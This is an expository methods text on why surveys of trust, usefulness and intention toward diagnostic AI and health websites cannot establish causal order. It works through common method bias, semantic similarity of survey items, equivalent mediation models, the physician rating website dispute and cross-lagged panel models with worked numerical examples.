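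Cicin and Gürkan instead checked how well the other variables predict each one, using the variance inflation factor. They named 3.3 as the strict limit, at which the other variables explain 70% of a variable's variation, but reported only that all values were below 5, which corresponds to 80%. Their published path coefficients and correlations imply a value of about 3.2 for intention, just below the strict limit. Like Harman's test, this check cannot separate a shared answering style from a real relation.

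Researchers can correct for response style by using a marker variable. They add a question that should have nothing to do with AI, such as one about the hospital car park, and treat its correlation with the other scales as the effect of style. If that correlation is 0.10, the correlation between trust and usefulness falls from 0.38 to (0.38 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.31. Correcting this figure for random error alone raises it to 0.40. The marker has to be subject to the same bias as the other questions. Answers about a car park may reflect a habit of ticking high numbers, but they won't reflect enthusiasm for new technology.

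Researchers can also separate the measurements in time, for instance by asking about trust first and usefulness a month later. This reduces the influence of passing moods and remembered answers. However, stable habits and enthusiasms still affect both sets of answers, and some people drop out. The beliefs may also change between the two surveys, which would lower the correlation for a reason unrelated to bias.

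One possible source of bias in TAM questionnaires is that they normally group the usefulness items together and the ease-of-use items together, so people might repeat their previous answer. Davis and Venkatesh (1996), in *A critical assessment of potential measurement biases in the technology acceptance model*, tested this in three experiments with two systems and 708 people. Some participants answered grouped items, while others answered the same items mixed together. Grouping had no significant effect on reliability, validity or the path coefficients. Participants found the mixed version more confusing and annoying, so Davis and Venkatesh recommended keeping the items grouped.

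These experiments are good evidence that grouping the items did not create TAM's results. They do not rule out the other sources of bias, because both groups of participants answered the same items in the same session. They also tested TAM's own scales, which do not include trust.

### Correlations that follow from the wording

A more radical criticism is that some survey results follow from the meaning of the questions. Someone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, and a researcher learns nothing about psychology from the correlation. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) use this example in *Predicting Survey Responses* to introduce their semantic theory of survey response, according to which the meanings of the items largely determine how answers to them correlate.

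They tested the theory on surveys about leadership, motivation and work. Two kinds of computer program scored how similar each pair of items was in meaning. One kind had learned from newspapers, business magazines and press releases which words occur in similar contexts, and the other used a dictionary-like database. Neither had access to anyone's answers. The researchers then checked how well these scores predicted the correlations between the items in real surveys:

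- 1,649 employees of a financial company: 79% of the variation in correlations
- 255 employees of a research agency: 53%
- 981 employees of the Norwegian armed forces: 47%
- 5,332 business students who took a personality test: 0.4%

In the research agency, motivation appeared to mediate the effect of leadership on work effort and work quality, but the similarity scores alone also produced a matching pattern. Factor analysis did not reveal the problem, and models generally fitted better where wording explained more of the correlations.

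The 79% depends partly on the researchers' own knowledge. Their programs rated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, so the researchers used leadership theory to decide which pairs of items should correlate negatively. They were right about 255 of the 264 negative correlations. They also report that when they added information about which scale each item belonged to, the average correlations between scales were identical to the real ones. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because a regression with a separate term for each pair of scales reproduces their averages automatically.

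Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, applied a similar method to TAM. They used about 85,000 business articles and, separately, about 163,000 general news articles to estimate how close TAM's items are in meaning. In both cases, the items grouped into usefulness, ease of use and intention, much as they do in people's answers. They then compared the text-based estimates directly with people's answers, using items from the 2003 survey of online shoppers. The coefficients for the shoppers differ from those in the original paper because the 2017 model leaves out trust.

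| Path | Shoppers' answers | Business articles | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use → usefulness | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Usefulness → intention | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Ease of use → intention | 0.31 | −0.14 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |

In the shopping research, the wording of the survey items alone reproduced the link between ease of use and usefulness almost exactly, but it hardly reproduced the links to intention. With Davis's original 1989 items, wording alone did reproduce a strong path from usefulness to intention. The difference is probably due to the intention items, which in the shopping research are about paying by credit card and giving the shop information, and share little language with the usefulness items. In medical surveys, intention items about specific actions, such as opening the AI reading on the next ten films, might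 also reduce the overlap in wording.

Gefen and Larsen intended to praise TAM, not refute it. They suggest newspapers may connect ease of use with usefulness because the connection is real and well known. A correlation that a computer can predict from text may therefore still describe how people think. They also found that forcing the item loadings to match the text made the model fit the shoppers' answers significantly worse, so the answers contain information that the wording does not.

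Gefen, Fresneda and Larsen extended the method to trust, using psychology textbooks as the text, and recovered the expected links between familiarity, trust and intention. But the trust items all open with the same long phrase about past experience with the shop, and the program gave the items on honesty and predictability a similarity of 1.00, the maximum. Some of the result therefore reflects repeated phrasing. Neither study analysed trust and usefulness items together, so it is unknown how much repeated phrasing affects the link between them.

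Another reply is that the wording of items predicts the relations between them but not how high people score on them, as *Culture Blind Leadership Research* (Arnulf and Larsen, 2020) makes clear. The theory therefore casts doubt on the path coefficients, but a hospital can still learn from a survey that its staff have little trust in the software.

### Predictions from language models

Newer language models predict survey correlations better than the programs of 2014, including in personality tests. *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales* (Hommel and Arslan, 2025) describes a model trained to predict these correlations. In a preregistered test on new items, its predictions correlated at 0.59 with the real correlations between items and at 0.84 with those between whole scales. Acceptance researchers estimate the relationships between whole scales,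 where the predictions are more accurate.

Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, compared the wording of a 50-item personality questionnaire with answers from 874,434 people. The closer two items were in meaning, the more alike people tended to answer them, with a correlation of 0.46. The near-zero result for personality in 2014 therefore seems partly due to weaker programs, although this was a different questionnaire. They also review evidence that patterns in answers can differ from patterns in wording. In a Japanese study of psychiatric symptoms, insomnia and physical complaints went together in people's answers but not in the language of the items, probably because the same people tend to have both.

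Language models' answers to questionnaires show what results can arise without any human beliefs. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a work survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The models got the direction of the main relations right, but they also produced significant indirect effects on four of seven mediation paths that were absent from the employees' answers. A similar audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), found between zero and six false paths out of seven, depending on the model, with a median of two among ordinary generative models. Plausible mediation can arise from learned associations between ideas, so a significant indirect effect from trust through usefulness to intention is weaker evidence than it looks.

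Text analysis may also help solve the problem. *Measuring the menu, not the food* (Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, 2024) suggests measuring how similar two sets of items are in meaning while designing a questionnaire, and perhaps replacing a marker variable with people's tendency to answer according to the items' meaning. Researchers studying diagnostic AI could measure the similarity between their trust and usefulness items before recruiting any doctors.

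### Self-rated and tested comprehension

Surveys usually measure comprehension, the first stage of the sequence, by asking people how well they understand AI. The Emirates survey showed how far these self-ratings can differ from tested knowledge.

Experiments with explanations have found similar gaps. Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed people without technical training how much each factor had contributed to individual AI decisions. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a model's output with and without explanations. They did not find that people's ratings of an explanation predicted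 how much it helped.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions, which leads them to believe they understand doctors better than algorithms. When people rate their understanding of AI as low, they may therefore partly be comparing it with an inflated sense of how well they understand doctors.

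Self-ratings measure the relevant cause if the theory is that people trust a system because they feel informed. If the theory is that trust grows because people can see why the system is right, researchers need to test whether people understand it. A test also avoids some common method variance, because a habit of giving high ratings does not produce correct answers.

Good tests are harder to write than rating scales. The true-or-false statements in the Emirates survey did not form a consistent scale, partly because someone can know one fact about AI without knowing another. In a more direct test, a radiologist would look at 20 new films and predict which ones the software will mark and where it is likely to be wrong.

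## Why correlations from a single survey do not establish causal order

A cross-sectional survey measures every variable once, at the same time, in the same people. It can show that understanding, trust and perceived usefulness are correlated, but not which influences which, even if the questionnaire measures each one separately and without error. Researchers who conclude that one belief produces another have to take the direction from another source, usually a theory.

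### A survey of 30 medical students

Seitenov, Bekbussinova and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Explainable AI Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis Systems*, infer most of the usual sequence from two correlations. Their subject is explainable AI, meaning AI that gives reasons for its output in a form people can follow. They gave an online questionnaire to 30 students of medicine, dentistry and pharmacy, aged 18 to 27, and found these correlations:

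- between knowledge of explainable AI and trust in AI-supported decisions: 0.48
- between confidence in AI-assisted diagnoses and perceived usefulness: 0.60

They conclude that "understanding has a direct impact on trust", and that trust then shapes perceived usefulness and readiness to use explainable AI.

With only 30 people, both correlations are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.72 for knowledge and trust, and from about 0.31 to 0.79 for confidence and usefulness. The link between knowledge and trust could therefore be anywhere from weak to strong.

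The two correlations also don't share a middle variable. Knowledge correlates with trust in decisions, while usefulness correlates with confidence in diagnoses, and the researchers list trust and confidence as separate scales. Their abstract instead gives 0.60 as the correlation between knowledge and usefulness. That would count against the sequence, because if knowledge affected usefulness only through trust, it could not correlate more strongly with usefulness (0.60) than with trust (0.48). In a sample this small, however, the difference could easily be chance.

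Nobody in the study used a working explainable system, so the students were rating an idea. Some items, such as "Clearer explanation increases trust", also state the theory the survey was meant to test. Agreement with such an item shows that students find the theory plausible but does not measure how much they trust AI.

Some of the published figures cannot be right. Seitenov and colleagues report that 24 of the 30 students gave the top score of 5 when asked whether explanations help them understand, and that the average answer was 4.07. Even if the other six had all answered 1, the average would have been 4.2. The averages for three other items are also too low, given how many students gave the top score and the lowest answer reported. The researchers also write that their model accounted for 48–52% of the variance, but the squares of their two correlations are 23% and 36%.

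These faults make the survey weak evidence about medical students. A flawless survey of 3,000 doctors would give much more precise correlations, but it would not establish causal order either.

### Different arrows, same correlations

Suppose that trust and confidence really were one variable in the student survey. At least three models would then fit the two correlations:

- Understanding raises trust, and trust raises usefulness.
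- Usefulness raises trust, and trust raises understanding, perhaps because students read up on tools they already rely on.
- Trust raises both of the others, which do not affect each other.

All three models predict the same correlation between understanding and usefulness, 0.48 × 0.60 = 0.29, because in each of them trust is the only connection between the two. They would therefore fit equally well whatever correlation the survey found, perfectly if it was 0.29 and poorly if it was 0.50. Statisticians call such models equivalent, and no fit statistic can distinguish them.

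In a fourth model, understanding and usefulness both raise trust but have no other connection, so they should not correlate with each other. A survey with enough respondents can therefore distinguish this model from the other three, which predict a correlation. It would need about 90 respondents to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.29 from zero.

Longer causal chains have more versions that predict the same correlations. The chain from understanding through trust and usefulness to intention has four, each starting at a different variable, with all the arrows pointing away from it. In one version, people first find the software useful, which leads them to intend to use it and, separately, to trust it and then learn how it works.

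Most published models also include direct arrows, which make the problem worse. In the invented survey of radiologists, trust correlated with usefulness at 0.60, usefulness with intention at 0.70, and trust with intention at 0.50. In the usual model, trust had an indirect effect of 0.375 on intention, through usefulness. The same three correlations also fit the reverse model, from intention through usefulness to trust. Its indirect effect is 0.70 × 0.49, or 0.34, and its direct path is 0.16. A researcher could report that "usefulness partially mediates the effect of intention on trust" with equal statistical support. This order is conceivable, since a radiologist who has already agreed to try the software may look for reasons to think well of it.

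Three variables can be arranged in six causal orders, and if an arrow links every pair, each order reproduces the three correlations exactly. Some researchers try several orders and prefer the one with the largest indirect effect. In the invented survey, they would choose trust before usefulness (0.375) over usefulness before trust (0.60 × 0.125 = 0.075). But each figure estimates an effect only if its assumed arrows are correct, so comparing them cannot show which arrows are correct.

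Methodologists have known about the problem of equivalent models for decades. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) return to it in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class* because psychologists still rely on the three-variable mediation model to explain behaviour. They use two recent articles from a widely read psychology journal to show how equivalence complicates causal claims.

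For the same reason, the good fit that Choudhury and colleagues and Pham and colleagues reported does not by itself support their decision to put usefulness before trust.

### One attitude behind three answers

The correlations may also arise without any of the beliefs affecting another. Suppose that radiologists differ in their enthusiasm for new technology, and that this alone makes their answers about trust, usefulness and intention correlate. If each answer correlates at 0.70 with enthusiasm, any two of them correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49.

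A researcher who has not measured enthusiasm then fits the usual mediation model. The path from trust to usefulness is 0.49. The path from usefulness to intention, with trust held fixed, is:

(0.49 − 0.49 × 0.49) / (1 − 0.49²) = 0.33

Multiplying the two paths gives an "indirect effect" of 0.16, a third of the total effect, even though no belief in this example affects any other. With 200 respondents, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.09 to 0.24, so the researcher would report significant partial mediation.

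Radiologists' enthusiasm for technology may be a confounder, an outside cause that makes two variables correlate. Such confounding differs from common method variance because enthusiasm changes what radiologists believe and not only how they fill in a form, so better questionnaires would not remove it. Kauttonen's Finnish survey gives some reason to expect this confounding, since general attitudes to technology predicted people's answers better than the particular AI application did.

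Researchers usually address this problem by measuring the outside cause and holding it fixed. In this example, controlling for a perfect measure of enthusiasm would reduce the correlation between trust and usefulness from 0.49 to zero. Controlling for a scale with a reliability of 0.70 would reduce it only to 0.22, because people with the same score would still differ in their real enthusiasm. The researcher would also have to identify every other common cause, such as a respected colleague's opinion, and measure each one well.

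The choice of model matters most when a hospital acts on it. The models in the table all reproduce the invented survey's correlations of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50 exactly, but their forecasts differ widely for a campaign that raises radiologists' trust by one standard deviation and changes nothing else directly.

| Model | Expected rise in intention, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Trust affects usefulness, and both affect intention | 0.50 |
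| Usefulness affects trust, and both affect intention | 0.125 |
| Intention affects usefulness, and both affect trust | 0 |
| One outside cause affects all three | 0 |

### The dispute over physician rating websites

Researchers have debated this problem in print over a model similar to those for diagnostic AI. In *The Impact of Social Influence on the Intention to Use Physician Rating Websites*, Guetz and Bidmon (2022) studied sites where patients rate their doctors. Their model draws on UTAUT. In it, social influence raises the credibility of the sites, credibility raises performance expectancy, and performance expectancy raises the intention to use them. Credibility was measured by whether the sites seemed reliable and trustworthy to respondents, so the model puts something close to trust before usefulness. It also has a direct arrow from each variable to every later one.

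In a survey of 518 people in Austria, all six paths between the model's four variables were positive and significant. Konerding (2023), in *The Problem of Investigating Causal Relationships Between Cognitive and Evaluative Variables*, replied that the data did not support the causal direction of any path, since any other order of the variables would produce a similar pattern. For example, Konerding wrote, the data gave just as much evidence for a model that runs backwards, from intention to social influence.

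The published correlations are enough to check this. These are the standardised indirect effects that pass through both credibility and performance expectancy in three of the possible orders:

- social influence → credibility → performance expectancy → intention: 0.046
- social influence → performance expectancy → credibility → intention: 0.052
- intention → credibility → performance expectancy → social influence: 0.050

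Putting usefulness before trust gives a slightly larger effect than the published order, but this is no reason to prefer it, because all 24 possible orders of the four variables fit these correlations exactly. Konerding's claim of a similar pattern is slightly overstated for individual paths. For example, if the backwards model puts performance expectancy before credibility, the path from credibility to social influence is only 0.02.

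Guetz and Bidmon had also run an experiment with 194 people, mostly students and staff of an Austrian university. They asked a randomly assigned group to imagine that someone important to them had recommended the rating sites. All participants then rated the sites' credibility, their performance expectancy and their intention to use the sites. The imagined recommendation raised credibility by 0.57 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, but left intention unchanged. Guetz and Bidmon concluded that the recommendation still affected intention indirectly, through credibility and then performance expectancy.

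Opposite effects can cancel out, so Konerding's objection that nothing can mediate an effect that does not exist is stricter than necessary. Guetz and Bidmon's coefficients imply that the recommendation raised intention by 0.12 points through credibility and performance expectancy together and by 0.07 through credibility alone, but lowered it by 0.19 through performance expectancy alone and by 0.04 directly, for a total close to zero. However, the two negative effects depend on coefficients that were not significant, and the calculation assumes that credibility comes first.

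Konerding's other objection is harder to answer because the experiment randomized only the recommendation. The links among the three ratings were therefore as cross-sectional as those in the survey. The experiment shows that a recommendation can make a website more credible, but not whether credibility comes before or after performance expectancy.

In *Authors' Reply*, Guetz and Bidmon (2023) defended their approach as normal practice. They wrote that UTAUT researchers usually test their models with cross-sectional surveys, and that the journal had recently published other mediation models based on such data. They said they had gone further than those studies by manipulating one variable. They also cited *Do Not Cross Me* (Spector, 2019), a defence of cross-sectional designs, and pointed out that they had already discussed the limitations. Their original article does acknowledge that researchers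 could set up "alternative effect chains" with the same survey data.

They added that Konerding had misstated the direction of influence in their model, apparently referring to the example that Konerding had deliberately reversed. They also doubted that anyone could meaningfully manipulate the credibility of an online portal, although the recommendation they had just imagined did so. Konerding had suggested a 1983 experiment as a better design, which they criticised for relying on 153 undergraduates.

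None of these replies gives a reason to put credibility before performance expectancy. The method's common use shows that reviewers accept it but does not show that it works. Spector's article also supports Guetz and Bidmon less than they suggest, because it advises against testing mediation with a cross-sectional design.

### Effects that take time

A single survey can mislead researchers even when they assume the correct causal order. A radiologist's trust in diagnostic software takes time to change how useful she thinks it is, and that opinion takes time to change her plans to use it. A survey taken at one moment measures all three before these effects are complete.

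Maxwell and Cole (2007), in *Bias in Cross-Sectional Analyses of Longitudinal Mediation*, used hypothetical data on 100 families to show how large the error can be. In their example, a researcher asks whether parents' depression leads to depression in their children by way of problematic parenting. The researcher first measures everything once and finds these correlations:

- parents' depression and problematic parenting: 0.37
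- parents' depression and children's depression: 0.27
- problematic parenting and children's depression: 0.23

The usual calculation gives a direct effect of 0.22 and an indirect effect of 0.05. Parenting therefore seems to mediate only 19% of the total effect, and the indirect effect is not clearly different from zero.

The researcher then measures the same families twice more and fits a model in which each variable also depends on its own earlier value. The indirect effect is now 0.08 out of a total effect of 0.09, so parenting mediates 88%. The correlations within each of the three rounds were essentially the same, so simply repeating the single survey would have led to the same wrong answer each time.

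The two analyses differ because depression and parenting habits persist. A child's depression today has partly carried over from last year, and so has whatever caused it then. A correlation measured at one time mixes what has carried over with the current effect of one variable on another.

The opposite error can also occur, in which a single survey shows mediation where there is none. Suppose a radiologist's trust last winter raised both her opinion of the software's usefulness and her intention to use it. If her trust has changed since then, controlling for her current trust will not remove that earlier influence. Perceived usefulness will then appear to affect intention even if it does not.

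Maxwell and Cole reviewed 72 studies of mediation that five leading psychology journals published in 2005. In 53% of them, the tests of mediation were essentially cross-sectional, including some in which researchers had collected data at several times but ignored the timing. Only seven studies measured the cause, the mediator and the outcome at three successive times, and only one of these took account of earlier levels of both the mediator and the outcome.

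### Objections to acceptance surveys as a genre

Some critics have concluded that researchers should largely stop running surveys of this kind. The *European Journal of Transport and Infrastructure Research* (EJTIR) has made this its editorial policy. Transport researchers use TAM and the theory of planned behaviour to study new vehicles and travel habits, much as health researchers study diagnostic AI. The journal's *Note on the use of social-psychological theories in (travel behavior) research* acknowledges that these models usually explain 40–50% of the variation in behaviour. It argues that this is not scientific progress, because good fit, even in many repeated studies, cannot support the assumed directions of causation, and untested models may fit equally well or better.

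The note also criticises the advice researchers draw from their models, which is typically to run information campaigns aimed at whichever belief correlates most strongly with the behaviour. If the causal process differs from the model, such a campaign may have no effect or even the opposite effect. And a finding that people prefer useful technology does not show how to make a technology more useful. EJTIR is therefore "very hesitant" to accept such papers, or even send them out for review, unless they do more than apply the theory to a new technology or context.

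The note overstates its case when it suggests that surveys cannot falsify these theories, since a model that leaves out some arrows can fail to fit the data. But its criticism of policy advice does apply to diagnostic AI. Seitenov and colleagues recommend that training programmes teach students to interpret explanations and that developers build user-friendly interfaces. Both ideas are sensible, but the two correlations give little reason to expect either to raise trust.

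Information systems researchers, whose field produced TAM, had a similar argument in a 2007 issue of the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems*. In *Quo vadis, TAM?*, Benbasat and Barki called TAM one of the field's most influential theories, but argued that the intense focus on it had diverted attention from other questions and created an "illusion of progress in knowledge accumulation". So many people had extended the model separately that it was no longer clear which version was accepted.

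Straub and Burton-Jones (2007) argued in *Veni, Vidi, Vici* that researchers had never properly tested TAM for common method bias, so its links might be artefacts of the method. They recommended meta-analysis as one way to develop simpler models. Meta-analysis would help reduce the number of variables, but pooling cross-sectional correlations does not make the direction of causation any clearer.

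Three of the four researchers who created UTAUT, including Fred Davis, were more positive. In *Dead Or Alive?*, Venkatesh, Davis and Morris (2007) concluded that research on technology adoption had made excellent progress. But they also called for studies of interventions as a next step, and those studies would provide the evidence of causal order that a single survey lacks.

### The case for single surveys

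According to Spector, a causal claim requires researchers to show that the cause and the effect are related, that the cause comes first, that other explanations fail, and that there is a plausible mechanism. Spector defends cross-sectional surveys as a cheap and efficient way to meet the first requirement. If trust and perceived usefulness did not correlate at all, few people would pay for a year-long study of which comes first.

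He also argues that researchers expect too much from repeated surveys. He compares a causal chain to a pool shot in which the cue ball hits the 6 ball, which knocks the 12 ball into a pocket. A single photograph does not show which ball hit which. Photographs taken a tenth of a second apart would show the order clearly, but most photographs taken two seconds apart would show balls that have already stopped. Most repeated surveys use arbitrary intervals, and the process they are meant to capture has often already finished.

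Spector gives the example of American accountants, whose workload peaks before the tax deadline in April. A researcher who surveys them in October and again in April would be testing whether the October workload causes strain six months later. The researcher might find no effect, or even a negative one if the firm gives lighter autumn work to those who had the hardest spring. A single survey in April would show more accurately how workload and strain are related.

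This argument weakens the case for repeated surveys, but it doesn't make single surveys any better at showing causal order, as Spector accepts. He recommends single surveys when researchers don't yet know whether two variables are related or how long an effect takes, when they are exploring a new subject, or when they want to check a rival explanation. In his view, a correlation suggests where an intervention might be worth trying but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

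He also suggests asking people about the order of past events. A researcher could ask radiologists who have used the software for a year when they first found it helpful and when they stopped rechecking every film. They may misremember, or rearrange events to fit what they now believe. But hospital records could confirm some of the dates, and if many radiologists independently gave the same order, their agreement would be better evidence than any path coefficient from a single set of ratings.

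*Cross-Sectional Versus Longitudinal Survey Research* (Rindfleisch, Malter and colleagues, 2008) counted survey articles in two leading marketing journals and found that 94% were cross-sectional. It compared the two designs using a computer simulation and two sets of survey data on companies that develop products together. Under certain conditions, the cross-sectional results were about as valid as the longitudinal ones.

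They argue that time order is only one sign of causation. Another is coherence, meaning that the result agrees with theory and with what researchers already know. Some variables also have a natural order that a single survey can capture. For instance, a company acquires knowledge before using it to design a product, even if a manager reports on both in the same questionnaire.

Some variables in research on diagnostic AI have a natural causal order. A doctor's age may affect her trust in AI, but not the reverse. If her hospital installed the software in 2024, her opinion of it in 2026 cannot have caused the installation, although her department's opinions in 2023 might have. Trust and perceived usefulness have no such natural order, and coherence with theory doesn't settle the direction, because there are reasonable theories for both.

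Information systems researchers still debate the use of cross-sectional surveys. In *Cross-sectional research*, Maier, Thatcher and colleagues (2023) critically examine the design and present use cases and recommendations for the field.

### Prediction and ruling models out

Single surveys can also be used for prediction, which does not depend on the order of the beliefs. In the invented survey of radiologists, trust and usefulness together explain 50% of the variation in intention, whichever of the two comes first. A hospital could use the scores to forecast which departments will want the software and to decide how many licences to buy. But the forecast could fail once the hospital tries to change the scores. A campaign might raise radiologists' trust ratings without affecting whatever had made trusting radiologists keen to use the software.

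Correlations from a single survey can also help rule out models, because a missing correlation can count against both causal orders. Tran and colleagues found almost no link between performance expectancy and initial trust among the Vietnamese medical students after controlling for social influence and effort expectancy. This is evidence against a strong direct effect in either direction, though the small sample makes the estimate imprecise.

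A survey can even help to separate the two orders if it includes something that affects only one of the beliefs directly. Suppose that some hospitals have a strong guarantee about how the manufacturer handles patients' data, and that this affects clinicians' trust but has no direct effect on usefulness. If the guarantee correlates with trust at 0.40 and trust correlates with usefulness at 0.60, the two orders make different predictions:

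- If trust affects usefulness, the guarantee should correlate with usefulness at 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24.
- If usefulness affects trust, the guarantee should not correlate with usefulness at all.

This test is valid only if the guarantee is linked to usefulness ratings through trust alone. Hospitals that negotiate good data guarantees may also buy better software or train their staff more thoroughly, which would raise usefulness ratings even if trust had no effect on the ratings.

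Measurement error also makes such tests less reliable. Cole and Preacher (2014), in *Manifest Variable Path Analysis*, warn that even a little error can make a correct model appear wrong, while a lot of error can prevent researchers from rejecting a wrong one. Suppose the chain from understanding through trust to usefulness is correct, with true correlations of 0.48 and 0.60, and the trust scale has a reliability of 0.80 while the other two scales have no measurement error. The measured correlations with trust fall to 0.43 and 0.54, so the chain predicts a correlation of 0.23 between understanding and usefulness. The measured correlation would still be 0.29, and with enough respondents a researcher would wrongly reject the chain or add a direct effect that does not exist.

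## Studies that measure the same people more than once

Surveying the same people twice shows how their answers change. If a hospital questions its radiologists in January and again in June, researchers can see whether those who trusted the AI software most in January came to find it more useful by June, and whether those who found it most useful came to trust it more. The June answers cannot have caused the January answers, so the second survey rules out some causal orders that would fit the results of a single survey equally well.

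### How a cross-lagged model works

The usual method for such data is the cross-lagged panel model, which consists of two regressions. With all scores standardised, they are:

trust in June = a × trust in January + b × usefulness in January + error

usefulness in June = c × usefulness in January + d × trust in January + error

The coefficients a and c measure stability, or how far people who scored high in January still score high in June. The cross-lagged coefficients are b and d. A positive b means that among radiologists with equal trust in January, those who found the software more useful trusted it more in June. A positive d means that among radiologists who found it equally useful in January, those who trusted it more found it more useful in June. If trust comes first, d should be positive and b near zero. If usefulness comes first, b should be positive and d near zero. If each belief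 strengthens the other, both should be positive.

The regressions include each belief's earlier value because beliefs persist. Suppose that trust and usefulness correlate at 0.60 in January, and that each correlates with its own June value at 0.70. Even if neither belief affects the other, trust in January should then correlate with usefulness in June at 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. If the survey finds 0.52 instead, the difference is evidence of an effect:

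d = (0.52 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.16

If the correlation between usefulness in January and trust in June is 0.45, the same calculation gives b = 0.05. These results would favour the trust-first order.

The two error terms may also correlate, for example because a training day in March raised both beliefs. Fast effects can also contribute to this correlation. If a rise in trust makes the software seem more useful within a day, much of that effect will appear as a correlation between the June errors, which doesn't show which belief affected the other.

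### Stable differences between people

The main objection to this model is that lasting differences between people can appear in its results as effects over time. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that the model can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about whether an effect exists, which of two effects is larger, and whether an effect is positive or negative. The model assumes that there are "no trait-like individual differences that endure" (Hamaker et al., quoted in the tutorial *A better cross-lagged panel model, from Hamaker et al. (2015)*, 2017).

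Suppose that radiologists differ in their enthusiasm for technology, that this enthusiasm never changes, and that neither trust nor usefulness affects the other. In both surveys, enthusiasm correlates with trust at 0.80 and with usefulness at 0.60. Trust then correlates with its own later value at 0.64, usefulness with its own later value at 0.36, and trust with usefulness at 0.48, whether in the same survey or across the two. The cross-lagged coefficients are:

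- from trust to usefulness: (0.48 − 0.36 × 0.48) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.40
- from usefulness to trust: (0.48 − 0.64 × 0.48) / (1 − 0.48²) = 0.22

In this case, neither trust nor perceived usefulness affects the other, but a researcher would report that each raises the other and that trust has the stronger effect. Trust looks stronger only because its scale reflects enthusiasm more closely.

Hamaker and colleagues' alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, splits each score into three parts:

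trust score = average for that survey + the person's usual difference from the average + the deviation on that occasion

The model also separates each person's usual rating of usefulness from deviations around it, then applies the two cross-lagged equations to the deviations alone. The coefficient d now measures whether a radiologist who trusts the software more than she usually does will later find it more useful than she usually does. Her general enthusiasm is part of her usual level, so it no longer counts as an effect.

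This version needs at least three surveys. Measuring two beliefs twice gives ten figures (four variances and six covariances), which are too few to estimate the model's 13 unknowns. Measuring them three times gives 21 figures for 20 unknowns.

Some researchers still defend the older model, arguing that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences, which the newer model sets aside. Hamaker (2023) reports this argument in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* rejects such defences. The newer model seems closer to a hospital's practical question of whether raising a radiologist's trust would change her own opinion of the software.

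Random intercepts remove only stable differences between people. If an update makes the software more accurate in March, radiologists might trust it more by April and find it more useful by June. Trust would then predict later perceived usefulness even though the update caused both changes.

### The interval between surveys

The size of a cross-lagged coefficient depends on the time between surveys. Suppose each belief keeps 80% of its deviation from one week to the next, and a one-point rise in trust raises perceived usefulness by 0.10 points a week later. The coefficient from trust to usefulness over k weeks is then k × 0.8^(k − 1) × 0.10, which is 0.10 after one week, 0.20 after five weeks and 0.01 after six months. Three research teams could therefore study the same process and report a small effect, a moderate effect and no effect.

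The time between surveys can also affect whether trust appears to come before perceived usefulness or after it. A clear explanation might raise trust and then usefulness within days, while useful results might take months to build trust. Surveys a week apart would mostly detect the first effect, and surveys six months apart the second. Researchers rarely know in advance how long each effect takes, so they have good reason to survey people several times at different intervals.

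### Students who used health websites

The closest evidence on trust and usefulness in health comes from students looking up health information online. In *Understanding trust and perceived usefulness in the consumer acceptance of an e-service*, Mou, Shin and Cohen (2017) surveyed students twice, about five weeks apart. They found that trust and perceived usefulness were important for acceptance both early and later, and that using a site changed how useful students thought it was.

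*Trust and Risk in Consumer Acceptance of E-Services*, a doctoral thesis (Mou, 2015), gives detailed figures for a very similar study, with seven weeks between surveys. At a South African university, 161 students each chose one of four health websites, such as WebMD, completed some search tasks on it and then rated it. Only 74 returned for the second survey, and 70 gave usable answers. The average ratings of trust, usefulness and intention did not change significantly.

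| Path | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Trust → usefulness | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Trust → intention | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Usefulness → intention | 0.29 | 0.20 |

All six paths were significant. Students who had used the site more between the surveys found it more useful in the second (0.17) but did not trust it more (−0.01). Trust was strongly linked to confirmation (0.56), which means that the site had been better than the student expected.

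These results seem to support the view that trust comes before usefulness, but each of the two paths from trust to usefulness connects answers from the same session. Mou did not include a path from either belief in the first survey to either belief in the second, so the study's evidence on which belief comes first is equivalent to that of two separate surveys of the same people.

The link between use and usefulness has a similar weakness. Students reported their use in the second questionnaire, so those who thought well of the site by then may have remembered using it more. They also used the sites very little, averaging 0.43 on a scale that started at "not at all".

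One path in the model does connect the two surveys. It runs from intention in the first to use in the second, with a coefficient of 0.19. The model explained only 7% of the variation in use, and the correlation between intention and later use was 0.23. In the 14-week study that tested TAM in 1989, the correlation between intention at the start and use at the end was 0.35. That study's higher figure of 0.63 came from asking about intention and use at the same time.

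Mou's thesis also gives the correlations needed for a rough cross-lagged test:

- trust and usefulness, first survey: 0.51
- trust and usefulness, second survey: 0.58
- trust in the first survey and trust in the second: 0.14
- usefulness in the first survey and usefulness in the second: −0.14
- trust in the first survey and usefulness in the second: −0.08
- usefulness in the first survey and trust in the second: −0.11

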